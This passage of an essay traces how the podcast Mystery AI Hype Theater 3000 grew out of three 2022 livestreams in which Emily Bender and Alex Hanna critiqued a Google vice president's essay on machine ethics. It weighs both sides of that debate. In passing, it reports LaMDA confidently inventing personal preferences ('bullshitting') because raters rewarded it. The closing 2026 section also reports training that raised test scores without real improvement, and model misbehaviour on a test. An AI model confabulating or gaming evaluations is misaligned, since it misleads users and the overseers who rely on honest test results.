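# How Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 began: from a 2022 livestream to a podcast

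## The hosts, the institute and the idea for the show

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is a show in which the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read texts about artificial intelligence aloud and critique them, joking as they go. They focus on AI hype, by which they mean claims that overstate what AI systems do or will do. They call the text, talk or video they critique in an episode the "artifact".

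The show began on 31 August 2022 as a livestream on the live-video site Twitch, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bender and Hanna planned a single session on a long essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, but needed three to get through it. They released the first recording as a podcast nine months later, titled *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), and have continued the show since. The episode of 16 November 2026, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), is about the Democrats' dealings with the AI industry after the US elections.

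A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large collection of text to predict missing or next words. To produce text, it starts with the beginning of a sentence and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the sentence and repeats the step. LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's model for conversation and is the main example in Agüera y Arcas's essay. It was already famous by then because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed in June 2022 that it was sentient. Value alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values.

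### Bender, Hanna and DAIR

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington. Her older research is in computational linguistics, where she builds grammars of many languages that computers can use and works on how to represent meaning in a computer. She told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that this work is fairly far from the argument about hype, except that it informs her view of what language is and what understanding it involves. Around the start of 2017, she also began studying the effects of language technology on society. Both lines of work became relevant when people began to describe language models as machines that understand and think. On the show's second stream, Bender and Hanna's *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (2022), Bender, who had no interest in building AI herself, gave two reasons for being there: claims about AI kept intruding on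 her own field, and they seemed to be leading to harm.

Bender's best-known work on the subject is the 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot is a language model, which, according to the paper, strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. The paper warns of the money and energy that ever larger models consume, of hidden biases in training text too vast for anyone to inspect, and of readers mistaking fluent output for the work of a mind. Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who used the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2022) listed three further collaborators in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, her slides for a later talk.

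The names are missing because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected, and her employment ended within days. Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, wrote that she had resigned and that the paper had ignored too much relevant research. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Hanna said on the second stream that she took the essay's remarks about AI ethicists as an implicit reference to Bender, Gebru and the paper, so the hosts were not neutral reviewers of the essay.

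Hanna had worked on the same Google team. She holds degrees in computer science, mathematics and sociology, according to DAIR's *Alex Hanna*, and taught at the University of Toronto before joining Google. Her early research was on social media and social movements. From about 2017 she studied the datasets used in AI systems and the people whose labour produces them. She left Google on 2 February 2022, as Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) reported, and started the next day as director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

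Gebru had founded DAIR, a nonprofit, two months earlier. Its mission is AI research rooted in communities and free of large technology companies' influence. Hanna explained in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, published by Communications of the ACM, that this means starting with people the industry usually leaves out, including Black and Indigenous people, disabled people and people on low incomes. One research fellow built an image dataset to trace how apartheid's geography has changed in South Africa, and another studied data labelers in Argentina and Bulgaria. Foundations pay for most of DAIR's work, largely through grants without conditions. Gebru also wanted DAIR to earn some of its own money so that it would not start catering to its funders.

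A comedy stream is an odd fit with projects like these, but mocking hype plausibly helps to slow the companies down, which Gebru said in the same interview has to be done alongside investing in alternatives. She also complained that critics get so bogged down in demonstrating harm that they stop imagining what technology they would want to build. DAIR's support was modest at first; by the second stream it was paying for a live captioner.

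### Papers, then group chats

Bender and Hanna met on Twitter while joking about something. When Hendrix asked what it was, Hanna could not remember. Hanna was already working with three other researchers. In 2020, when everyone was at home and online, the four invited Bender to their weekly Zoom meetings, which led to papers.

Deb Raji led *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. The title comes from a Sesame Street story in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything, opens a door marked "everything else" and finds himself outside in the world. Raji and her co-authors argue that no test set can represent ability in general, just as no museum can hold the whole world. Amandalynne Paullada led the other paper, *Data and its (dis)contents*, which surveys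 how machine learning researchers use data and the criticisms of their practice. On the show's third birthday, Hanna and Bender (2025) counted three publications from the group and mentioned that they had first met in person only in March of that year, after making more than fifty episodes and writing a book together.

The meetings stopped when the papers were done, but the group chat continued. Bender told Hendrix that its members used it to "collectively and quietly roll our eyes" at the worst things they saw. There were other chats too, including one with Gebru and Mitchell. On the second stream, Bender presented the show as a way to let the public in on these conversations. Hanna liked the idea of turning a group chat into a broadcast and compared it to *Vibe Check*, a podcast whose hosts had done the same.

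### Why not write another reply?

Both hosts had been answering hype in Twitter threads and blog posts for some time. In April 2022 the New York Times Magazine ran a long piece by Steven Johnson, "A.I. Is Mastering Language". Bender answered it with a blog post, *On NYT Magazine on AI* (2022), telling readers in the subtitle to resist the urge to be impressed, and later recorded an audio version. She had also replied to an earlier blog post by Agüera y Arcas. Bender's *Media*, a list of her public writing, includes a Seattle Times piece from 11 May 2022 against being dazzled by claims of artificial intelligence, and a Guardian piece from 14 June about human-like programs and the Google engineers who fall for them.

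Videos and very long texts did not suit this treatment. A critic can quote an article line by line, but would first have to transcribe a talk, and bad academic talks were piling up on YouTube. Agüera y Arcas's August essay on Medium had a listed reading time of about an hour, and a reply to all of it would have been longer still. Bender, who had a day job, told Hendrix that going through the essay in writing would have been too tiring, but that reacting to it aloud could be fun, "especially with a buddy". She also passed on a journalist's remark that nobody gets paid to combat AI hype while lots of people get paid to put it out. If that is right, it matters a good deal how much work each reply takes. A livestream takes less work because the critics read and answer in one go, but it leaves them little time to check anything.

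The model for the show was *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television comedy that first aired in 1988. In it, a man and his robot companions are stuck on a spacecraft, where their captors make them watch bad old films, and they cope by mocking the films. Viewers see the film with the characters' silhouettes at the bottom of the screen. Fans call this riffing, which means commenting and joking over a work while it plays. Hendrix, who remembered the series from late-night television, thought it "kind of funny and kind of smart".

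Bender and Hanna took over the name, the jokes and the principle that the audience should have the artifact in front of them while they hear the criticism. But somebody has to read an essay aloud, and she can stop at any sentence for as long as she likes, which the characters in front of a running film cannot do. Hanna seems to have felt the difference. She picked a June 2025 episode, whose artifact was a video, as one of her favourites because in it they "were actually kind of doing" what the original series did.

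At an event in Seattle for the hosts' book, Anna Lauren Hoffmann pointed to another difference. The characters in the series have no choice about the films, so Hoffmann asked why Bender and Hanna were doing this voluntarily. Bender granted that they chose to make the podcast and to follow the news, but said there was still something "non-consensual" about it because everyone is being forced to undergo the hype. That explains why they might want relief, and Bender did call the podcast therapeutic when she spoke to Hendrix. It explains less well why anyone would seek out an hour-long essay that most people would never have opened. The reasons Bender gave on the second stream, her field and the harm, explain that better.

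### Whose idea it was

The hosts have told the show's origin story several times, and the versions differ. In 2023 Bender told Hendrix, without mentioning Mitchell, that the show started in a five-member chat left over from the joint papers. Bender came across a "really, really awful blog post", told the others that they had to give it the Mystery Science Theater treatment, and asked who was in.

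For the show's second birthday, the hosts wrote an account in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024), which puts the beginning in April 2022, four months before the essay. They had been discussing with Mitchell and others what to do about bad academic talks on YouTube, and it was "Meg's brilliant idea" to take the series as inspiration. Bender gave much the same account a year later. Somebody had given a talk that was all hype, she asked a group chat how to take down a video, and Mitchell proposed the format. Bender remembered the proposal in August 2022, when she was faced with the essay.

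The later versions are probably closer to what happened. On the second stream, six days after the first, Bender said that they had been "kicking around this idea for months". That fits a suggestion made in April, but not a format she thought of when she read an essay in August. The 2023 version does not really contradict the others, because Bender was answering an interviewer's question about where the idea came from and may have started at the point where somebody acted on it. It is harder to tell which chat was which. In the 2023 version, her call for volunteers went to the group behind the papers, which did not include Mitchell, while the newsletter reads as if the suggestion and the call came in the same chat.

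Mitchell had proposed the format for video, but Bender first applied it to a piece of writing. She had never seen the series and knew only the concept. In her message to the chat, she got the name wrong, writing "MST2k".

Hanna, who volunteered at once, was the Mystery Science Theater 3000 fan. She had grown up on late-night Comedy Central and had watched the film version several times. Accounts of her technical skill differ. The Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter describes her as "experienced with streaming", but when Bender said something similar to Hendrix the year before, Hanna corrected her: "Let me not give myself that much credit." She said they had learned as they went, including how to use Twitch.

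## How the first three livestreams were made

Bender and Hanna talked over Zoom, and Hanna relayed the call to Twitch. When they went live on 31 August 2022, the sound failed. Hanna told Hendrix that they had to download another streaming program and learn it during the stream. The program, OBS, combines cameras, screens and sound into one broadcast. The sound was fine by the start of the surviving recording, Bender and Hanna's *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 1* (2022), which opens with Hanna asking viewers whether it is "still trash" and saying they might have to reschedule if so.

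They had set aside an hour. The video on PeerTube, the site DAIR uses for the show, runs for 43 minutes and 13 seconds, so the trouble probably took up about a quarter of an hour. They also lost the part where they explained why they were doing the show, and had to explain it again the following week.

### A secret text

Bender compared the plan to reaction videos, in which people film themselves seeing something for the first time. She had read Agüera y Arcas's essay, and Hanna was not supposed to have read it, though Hanna admitted on air that she had skimmed it the night before. They kept the choice of text secret from the audience until the stream began. Anyone who had seen Hanna's promotional graphic would have expected a New York Times article, so Bender had to tell viewers that they would be discussing a different text.

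This gave the two hosts different jobs. Bender shared her screen, scrolled and knew what was coming. On her first reading she had found what felt like a howler in every paragraph or so, and she had already looked up at least one of the cited papers. Hanna didn't know what was coming and reacted with surprise. The drawback of the secrecy was that viewers who might have known something about the subject couldn't read the essay beforehand.

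The hosts read a sentence or a paragraph aloud and stopped whenever one of them objected, which happened most of the time. With about ten minutes left, Hanna hoped to reach at least the end of the opening section, and Bender said a week later that they had basically read the introduction. At the end of the hour, Bender showed viewers how little the scroll bar had moved. Hanna guessed that another ten or twenty thousand words remained and suggested two or three more sessions.

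### Whose channel was it?

The early streams probably did not go out on DAIR's own Twitch channel. The PeerTube descriptions of episodes 1, 2, 5 and 7 list an account called KateSilver538 for future streams, apparently a pun on Nate Silver, the election forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. The description of episode 8, which DAIR posted in March 2023, lists the institute's channel instead.

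DAIR does not name the owner of the older account. Hanna is the most likely candidate because she ran the streams. The descriptions cover where to find later streams, so it is an inference that the same account carried the one on 31 August. DAIR now invites people on its *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* page to subscribe to "our Twitch channel", but in 2022 it seems to have sponsored the show rather than broadcast it.

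### Mathy math

Late in the first stream, Bender lost patience with the phrase "an AI", objecting that it and the plural "AIs" make programs sound like individuals in the world. Hanna, who was reading the next lines, tried "a mathy model" instead and within a few minutes settled on "mathy math", plural "mathy maths". From then on, the hosts substituted it as they read the essay aloud, though Bender once forgot, said "AIs", and apologised.

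On 6 September they tried to define the term. Hanna wanted to reserve it for neural networks, which learn from examples, and exclude older AI programs that follow hand-written rules. She also liked using it in place of the plural "AIs". In the next stream they forgot to explain it until Timnit Gebru, who was watching, asked what it meant. Hanna then placed it in the tradition of Boaty McBoatface, the winning entry in a public poll to name a British research ship.

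Replacing "AI" with "mathy maths" works well as a joke in sentences about what "an AI" values or believes, because it is hard to imagine mathematics holding a view. The substitution makes a reader look closely at the claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. "Mathy maths design proteins" sounds just as silly, and AI programs do design proteins.

### Captions and chat

DAIR paid for a human captioner to type along from the first stream. Bender used the captioner as an example while the hosts were reading. She said that automatic speech recognition is useful even though the software understands no concepts, but that it was not yet as good as a person. The recording had not saved the captioner's text, so she had to correct YouTube's automatic subtitles by hand. The hosts had coined the term "mathy math" to stop people from talking about programs as if they were persons, and the software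 had usually transcribed it as "Matthew Math".

Once, when Bender was talking too fast, the software produced "vacuum apps". She told viewers about it on 6 September, in Bender and Hanna's *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 2* (2022). She thought the phrase was perfect because the systems are as empty as a vacuum and also suck up data. "Matthew Math" appears again in the transcript of the 2023 interview with Hendrix.

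Viewers commented in the chat, and the hosts read out what caught their eye. Some comments were heckling, in keeping with the show's format. When the essay got to artificial general intelligence, a viewer called Ben told everyone to drink, and another pictured Wittgenstein rolling in his grave, which the hosts wanted to see animated. Other comments added to the discussion. While Bender was explaining "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, viewers pointed out that people often use the idea against autistic people, and she passed that on. Another viewer noticed that the essay's passage on language and ethics had few citations. On 23 September, a roboticist confirmed from experience that industrial robots do not need ethics.

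The hosts also put links to books and papers in the chat, where they are easily lost once a stream ends. DAIR published reference lists with the second and third videos. On air, Hanna mistakenly called one of the hosts of the podcast *Vibe Check* Zack Snyder, the name of a film director, but the reference list gives the correct name, Zach Stafford.

The chat also turned the show into a series. Viewers began asking for more well before the first stream ended. Bender's favourite comment was the last one, that this had been agony and they had to do it again. The audience was small, at least at first. As the third stream started, Bender worried that nobody was there, then saw that there were seven viewers.

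### Why they could not finish

On Tuesday, 6 September, the hosts continued in the same way. Hanna had done no more preparation. They tried to go faster than the first time, but after 60 minutes and 7 seconds they had only reached the end of the first main section, "Misunderstanding Intelligence".

The essay was too long to read aloud in the hour they had planned. Medium listed its reading time as 64 minutes, which at the site's assumed rate of about 265 words a minute puts it at around 17,000 words. Reading that aloud at an ordinary speaking pace would take nearly two hours without any commentary. Going by the transcripts, the hosts read out roughly 900 words on 31 August and 1,700 on 6 September, or about 21 and 28 words a minute. Even at the faster rate, the whole essay would have taken around ten hours. Gebru seems to have suggested something similar in the chat of the third stream, because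 Hanna answered, "No. Timnit, we're not doing 10 episodes on this."

Much of the time went on digressions. A footnote about the board game Go led Hanna to the history of chess in AI. Citing an article by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, she explained that chess had become a stand-in for intelligence partly because it already had a ranking system, and that Cold War rivalry and ideas about masculinity had helped. She then asked whether competition with China had done the same for Go. A few pages later, the essay cited Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, as an example of a machine that runs on rigid rules, and Hanna spent several minutes defending him. The chess discussion is one of the better parts of the stream, and a stricter timetable would probably have cut both digressions.

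As they wrapped up, Hanna remarked that they were covering the essay about 200 words at a time. The next sections were about LaMDA and ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and the attack on the Stochastic Parrots paper came after those. Both hosts agreed to read ahead and mark what they wanted to critique.

### Reading ahead

By the last of the three recordings, on 23 September, Bender and Hanna had both read the whole essay, which Hanna called a slog (Bender and Hanna, 2022). Bender said of their old method, "It was just too slow," and they now took turns choosing passages. Hanna would give Bender a phrase to search for, Bender would bring it up on the shared screen, and they would discuss it before moving on. Bender said they were no longer being thorough, because it was time to be done.

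The third video ran 61 minutes and 48 seconds, bringing the total for all three to two hours and 45 minutes. The hosts still had to rush. With 14 minutes left, Hanna compared the session to a lightning round, and they skipped much of the essay.

Preparation made a different kind of criticism possible. Bender could open a footnote knowing what was in the cited paper, and Hanna could object to how Agüera y Arcas used sources throughout the essay, which requires reading past the introduction. But the audience now heard the passages that had annoyed the hosts most, rather than the argument in its original order. Someone who had watched only the third stream would have had little idea how the essay's claims were meant to support each other.

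The older method, objecting line by line, was unfair in its own way, because an introduction states conclusions before the author has defended them. When they reached the essay's plan to argue that language models understand concepts, Hanna wanted to know what "understanding a concept" meant. Bender, who had read ahead, said she thought they would get to that, but they ran out of time.

### What live ridicule is good for

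The unprepared streams show the hosts' reasoning as it happened, including mistakes that a finished article would normally leave out. On 6 September, Hanna read out a sentence in which Agüera y Arcas wrote that the physics of wheels and spokes may be universal, while people's ideas of what counts as a bicycle are not. She joked that she wasn't sure wheels and spokes were universal. A minute or so later, Bender pointed out that he had meant the physics. The text was on the screen, so viewers could check it themselves. The hosts also agreed with him at times. When he wrote that there is no ideal bicycle, or ideal justice, for our concepts to approximate, Hanna said "Fair enough," and Bender repeated it.

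Having two hosts helped, but they mostly shared the same views, and the author was not there to explain what he had meant. Both said at the outset that they were interested in the text and not the man, whom Bender had never met. They still joked about how a Google vice president found the time to write it. Bender told Hendrix in 2023 that she guessed most of the people they had pilloried either didn't know about the show or had decided not to draw attention to it.

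A more serious weakness is that the hosts sometimes judged things they had not looked up. Near the end of the second stream, Hanna came to a citation of a paper by fairness researchers. She said she hadn't read it, then described what she assumed it argued, that certain definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Earlier, Bender had asked who was at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI got its name. Hanna guessed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Bender didn't know either, but argued that the attendees were probably not well placed to make claims about human learning.

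Minsky was one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop. Papert was not there, and came to MIT only in the 1960s. Herbert Simon, whom Hanna mentioned as another big name in the field's histories, did take part, and he studied how people make decisions and solve problems. Bender may still be right that the workshop promised far more than anyone knew about learning, but her point about expertise depended on who attended. The hosts said they were guessing and asked the chat for help. They later dressed up for an episode devoted to Dartmouth, which Hanna remembered fondly on their anniversary show.

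Some of the podcast's critics object to its attitude more than to any errors. Hanna told Hendrix about a minor row on Twitter, where people had argued that critics should grant that the technology is very impressive before criticising it. She replied that this was not the podcast's purpose. She said the technologies already had "legions of celebrators" and were doing some interesting things, but "We don't have to celebrate it to criticize them."

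That seems right about praise, since a reviewer doesn't owe a product a compliment. In 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, the hosts have since defended mockery as a way to keep big tech's claims in check. But Hanna's reply doesn't answer a better version of the complaint. If hype means overstating what a system can do, a critic has to know what it can do, including anything impressive. Bender did this for speech recognition, which she said worked well enough for some purposes and some varieties of language. Doing the same for every claim in a 17,000-word essay takes testing and reading that two people can't do live on Twitch.

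## The essay they read and the case for and against it

Blaise Agüera y Arcas led Cerebra, a research team at Google, and invented federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays on people's own devices. He was talking to LaMDA well before the public could. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, published in the journal Daedalus in spring 2022, he argued that the statistics inside large language models amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", meaning any sense that a test could prove wrong. His August essay, "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", is about what that would mean for ethics.

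Bender and Hanna finished with the essay on 23 September. The next day, Agüera y Arcas gave a lecture on it, also titled *Can Machines Learn How to Behave?*, to Interspecies Internet, a group interested in communication with other species. He did not mention the show. He told the audience that most researchers in his field, and many critics, would object to his talk of "understanding", but that he would keep using the word.

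### Telling a machine what to do

His argument starts from the failure of older AI, in which researchers tried to write down facts and rules by hand and could not even define a bicycle. Programs that learn from examples recognise bicycles well, including silly ones. He thinks ethics works the same way. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have three built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming a human, and the plots come from robots following the laws to outcomes nobody wanted. People do not agree on exactly what "harm" or "human" covers, so anyone applying such a law needs judgment and worked examples, as courts do. He concluded that for ethics "programming is the wrong paradigm", in a passage that Bender and Hanna read out on the second stream.

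A machine that understood language could take its instructions in words that ordinary people can read, dispute and change. He wanted the machine to use these written values in its work, rather than have a company just list them on its website, and he did not want engineers, ethicists or lawyers to dictate them. In the lecture he said more simply that developers should ask a model for what they want, test it as they would test a person for a professional qualification, and release it only if it reliably passes. He did not promise perfect judgment, and he left open who gets to choose the values.

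The idea is attractive because a sentence of English could replace months of engineering, and outsiders could check what the sentence was. But it only works if the model can apply the sentence to cases that nobody listed.

### The blanks in Mount Melbourne

Agüera y Arcas used a Wikipedia sentence about Mount Melbourne, an ice-covered volcano in Antarctica, to explain where understanding might come from. A model in training has to fill in blanks in sentences like this one. He said that filling in "Mount Melbourne" requires obscure general knowledge, and filling in "volcano" requires understanding the passage. The article gives the size of the mountain's base in both kilometres and miles, so filling in "25 by 55" kilometres requires converting from 16 by 34 miles. He argued that no system could keep guessing well without learning more or less everything about language, from spelling to how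 people are likely to react.

Bender replied on the third stream that every blank tests the same thing: it is "always and only" a test of which word forms tend to occur where. She compared language to raindrops on a window: most people look through them at the view, linguists study the drops, and computer scientists act as if there were no window. In a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, she had argued that a system cannot learn meaning from the forms of language alone. The essay called her position similar to that of Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models. She objected that Marcus wants to build AI by a different method, while she wants people to stop making unfounded claims.

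She is right about the training task, but that does not settle what a model has to learn to do it well. If someone made up mileages that appeared on no web page, a model that always gave the right number of kilometres would have learned to convert units, even though it was trained only to predict words. The Mount Melbourne sentence is not evidence of this, because a model could have memorised it. But Agüera y Arcas also tried sentences he believed were new. When he told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", LaMDA took "it" to be the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, LaMDA said the violin had broken.

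Patterns in word use also carry a lot of information about the world. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan showed this with a much simpler system, built from counts of which words appear near each other (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, 2016). They measured how closely the system associated 50 job titles with words like "she" and "woman". The strength of these associations had a correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect) with the share of women in those jobs in the United States.

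The remaining question is whether any of it means anything to the model. Bender said that people get their concept of a bicycle from seeing, touching and riding bicycles as well as from hearing about them. In Daedalus, Agüera y Arcas had answered this kind of objection with the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. Keller is weaker evidence than he suggests, because she could feel a cheek and a breeze and used language to extend that experience, while LaMDA had only text.

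He also proposed dropping the idea of "fake understanding" until somebody can tell it apart from real understanding. That is sensible for an engineer who needs to know whether a system will work, but it does not refute Bender, whose argument does not depend on how many questions the system gets right.

### The nurse's coat pocket

The Turkish example is closer to his thesis, because in it he gives a model an ethical instruction in words. Turkish pronouns have no gender, so a Turkish sentence about a nurse with a hand in a coat pocket doesn't show whether the nurse is a man or a woman. Google Translate used to turn nurses into women and doctors into men. The team fixed this with specially trained models that offered both versions. Agüera y Arcas was proud of them, but he was disturbed that such a minor problem had taken so much work.

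Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA not to assume the gender of any profession, and gave oil rig workers and kindergarten teachers as examples. LaMDA replied "Okay" and then produced "The nurse put her hand in her coat pocket." He pointed out that it had assumed all nurses were female and asked it to try again, and this time it wrote "his/her". He told his audience that he had needed several attempts to get a satisfactory exchange and did not want to imply that it was reliable, but he found it very promising that it worked at all.

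The result was promising because a correction in plain English changed the output without anyone having to train a new model. But it is poor evidence for instructing a machine in advance, because the advance instruction failed. The second try succeeded only after someone had noticed the mistake, and a person who needs a translation from Turkish may not know that the original left the gender open. He did not say how many attempts went wrong. By his own standard of passing tests reliably before release, LaMDA was not ready to follow even this rule.

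On the stream, the hosts mostly criticized how he framed the problem. He had written that gendered assumptions in language are "such a small corner" of ethics. Hanna answered that feminist scholars have long treated gender as central to ethics, and cited Nancy Fraser's criticism of theories that neatly separate public from private life. Bender thought his argument failed even if the corner was small, because somebody still has to talk to the people a system will affect and find out what could go wrong, and that takes just as long whether the developer then writes English or code. She is right about that part of the work, but a general instruction could still spare developers the later engineering that had bothered him.

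### Who is accountable?

Bender's most frequent charge against the essay was "category error", which means describing something in terms that can't apply to that kind of thing, such as asking what Tuesday weighs. She made it on the first stream in response to his question about how to hold AIs, as well as their creators and users, morally accountable. She said accountability belongs to people, particularly those who have a choice. A customer who has to get past a bank's voice recognition system has very little choice compared with the people who built it or decided to install it.

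This argument is convincing about blame, because nobody can fine a language model or make it pay compensation. The comparison with professional qualifications also fails here. A doctor who passes her exams and then harms a patient can lose her licence, but when a model does harm, one can pursue only the people and companies behind it. However, when Agüera y Arcas spoke of holding models to account, he seems mainly to have meant testing them, which is possible with a machine. One can check whether a translation breaks a rule about gender, whether or not the translator is capable of guilt.

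In the essay he went further, writing that LaMDA could be described as having moral agency. He argued in the lecture that a search index is passive, whereas a chatbot gives answers that can be right or wrong, including morally if they affect the world. Hanna partly agreed, citing the sociologist Bruno Latour, who counted technologies among the actors in social life. But she said moral agency also requires intention and some thought about consequences. His argument doesn't show that LaMDA has either, since a road sign that points the wrong way also affects the world.

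Bender also denied that a machine has to understand values to act on them. She said designers build values into everything they make and can fit a machine to its surroundings without its understanding anything. That is true of an industrial robot, but a chatbot that will talk to anyone about anything runs into situations its designers never thought of, and there the essay has a point about judgment. Bender's answer was that people do not have to build such a chatbot.

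### Whether to build it at all

Both hosts thought he had taken this for granted. When he asked how anyone could realistically build larger models under ethical constraints, Bender suggested that maybe the answer was not to build them. Hanna said that talk of value alignment "already gives away the game", because people ask about these systems' values only after assuming that the systems have to exist. A week later Bender said she considered the real work of AI ethics to be deciding when, where and how to automate, and who should have a say.

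Agüera y Arcas had touched on the question. In the introduction he asked why anyone should bother with language models if they could do nothing useful, and in the lecture he said that he sometimes argued with his family about whether he should be doing this work. He told the audience that he believed in progress and credited it with the fall in extreme poverty. He thinks new ideas depend partly on how many minds there are, and since the human population will soon peak, he expects AI to make up for the shortfall.

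These are reasons to want capable machines, but they do not show that a bank should let one decide who gets a loan. The hosts were right to want that argued separately. Their objection does not bear on his thesis, though, because if companies build such systems anyway, it will be useful to be able to tell the systems what not to do.

The hosts argued more effectively when they questioned the "thoughtful human judges" whose decisions he wanted to use as the standard for a machine's. Bender said these judges would in practice be annotators, people who label data according to a guide, and that they can't necessarily tell when somebody else has been harmed. His own account of LaMDA supports this. Human raters scored sample answers for being sensible and specific. When asked for its favourite island, LaMDA got positive feedback for choosing Hawaii and negative feedback for "I don't know", though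 it had never been anywhere. He called the result "bullshitting" and admitted that its makers had asked for exactly this.

### A model of everything

Towards the end of the essay, Agüera y Arcas wrote that society should aim for a single model of all digital media, from every language, perspective and period. He also wanted it to include whale song, bacterial genomes and the chemical signals of fungi. Hanna responded with a line adapted from the newsletter writer Claire Stapleton, "That's colonialism, Sweetie." She compared the plan to the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb other societies by force. Some communities, including Indigenous ones, withhold certain knowledge from states and other outsiders, and she argued that merely including that knowledge in a model would be a form of domination. Bender added that the plan would not work anyway.

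In his lecture the next day, he gave a partial answer, though not in reply to Hanna. He said that no company should own the shared model. He proposed spreading the training across many computers, with some of it done on private data that never left its owners, and giving contributors something like voting shares in how to run the model. He acknowledged that for now only a few data centres could train models of this size.

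That would deal with a company taking the world's knowledge for itself. It does much less for a community that wants to stay out, because people who contribute nothing get no vote, and someone else may hand over their stories anyway. Requiring consent would answer much of Hanna's objection, but he did not mention such a requirement in the lecture. The charge of colonialism fits the human material in his plan much better than it fits the bacteria.

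### Checking the footnotes

Some of the hosts' criticisms are about whether his sources and borrowed phrases support what he uses them to argue, rather than whether machines understand.

Bender's best catch on the first stream was a citation in the essay's list of things that AI could already do. The list included "model people's states of mind" and cited *A Computational Approach to Measure Empathy and Theory-of-Mind from Written Texts* (2021). For that study, psychology students labelled sentences from 18,238 Korean diaries by how far the writer had considered other people's minds. "I saw a man walking down the street" only mentions someone, while "It must have been hard for them to continue working" considers their point of view. The researchers then trained BERT, an older Google language model, to reproduce the labels. The study does not support the essay's claim, because the diarists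 did the thinking about other minds and BERT only sorted their sentences.

Agüera y Arcas had more relevant evidence available. In the Daedalus article, he tells LaMDA that Alice left her glasses in a drawer and that Bob secretly moved them. LaMDA correctly answers that Alice will look in the drawer first. Psychologists have used puzzles like this for decades, so the training text probably contained plenty of them, but this one at least tests the right ability.

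The hosts' complaint about "veridical bias" holds up less well. "Veridical" means truthful, and he used the phrase for translations that make doctors male and nurses female at a time when most doctors are men and most nurses are women. Bender followed footnote 38 to a draft paper by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, could not find the phrase, and accused him of making it up and adding a footnote. The exact phrase is missing from the draft's results and from the main text of the later version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. But Bender also said that the researchers do not call it a bias, which seems wrong, because she had just read aloud a sentence in which they describe "our historic biases" as morally neutral, problematic "or even simply veridical". He had shortened their idea to two words, which is much less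 serious than inventing it.

Hanna was angriest about "hidden figures", his phrase for the women who programmed the early computer ENIAC in the 1940s. The phrase comes from the book and film about Black women who did calculations for NASA, among them Katherine Johnson, Mary Jackson and Dorothy Vaughan, none of whom he named. Hanna objected that he took the phrase without its history. The description is not false, since historians had also long overlooked the work of the ENIAC programmers, whom he did name. But he then called data scientists the hidden figures of deep learning, which is harder to defend because, as a viewer pointed out, data scientist was roughly the most hyped job title.

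The essay says that LaMDA has a limited short-term memory and cannot form lasting memories. In footnote 92, where a reader would expect a source, he wrote that many research groups were working on this and that it was unlikely to be a long-term roadblock. Bender called the footnote "a citation to the future", and it gives no evidence for its forecast. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, since chatbots can now handle much longer texts and use notes from earlier conversations, though developers mostly do this by saving text and feeding it back to the model.

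Hanna complained more broadly that he relied on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and on blog posts by Google and DeepMind. That is a reason to check the sources more carefully, but peer review would not have caught the problem with the Korean diaries. The study itself may be sound, and someone had to compare it with his sentence to find the problem, as Bender did.

### The argument in 2026

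In 2022 Bender said that language models only looked general and failed as soon as it mattered whether the output was true. That may have been fair to LaMDA, but it is not true of current models. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026). Agüera y Arcas's idea of giving models written principles is now part of how companies train them. Anthropic, for example, has a constitution that describes how its Claude models should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents about the constitution improved behaviour, and that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. When they trained directly on cases like those in the test,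 the scores rose but separate audits showed no improvement, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on a test before release. Jack Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The hosts were therefore too dismissive of what the models could do, while Agüera y Arcas was partly right about instructing machines in words but too optimistic about how easy it would be. Bender and Koller's argument about meaning is still open, because a correct proof does not show whether its words mean anything to the model that produced it. Better behaviour also does not make a model answerable for harm, and who should answer for it remains a question about the people who build and use these systems.

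## From livestream to produced podcast

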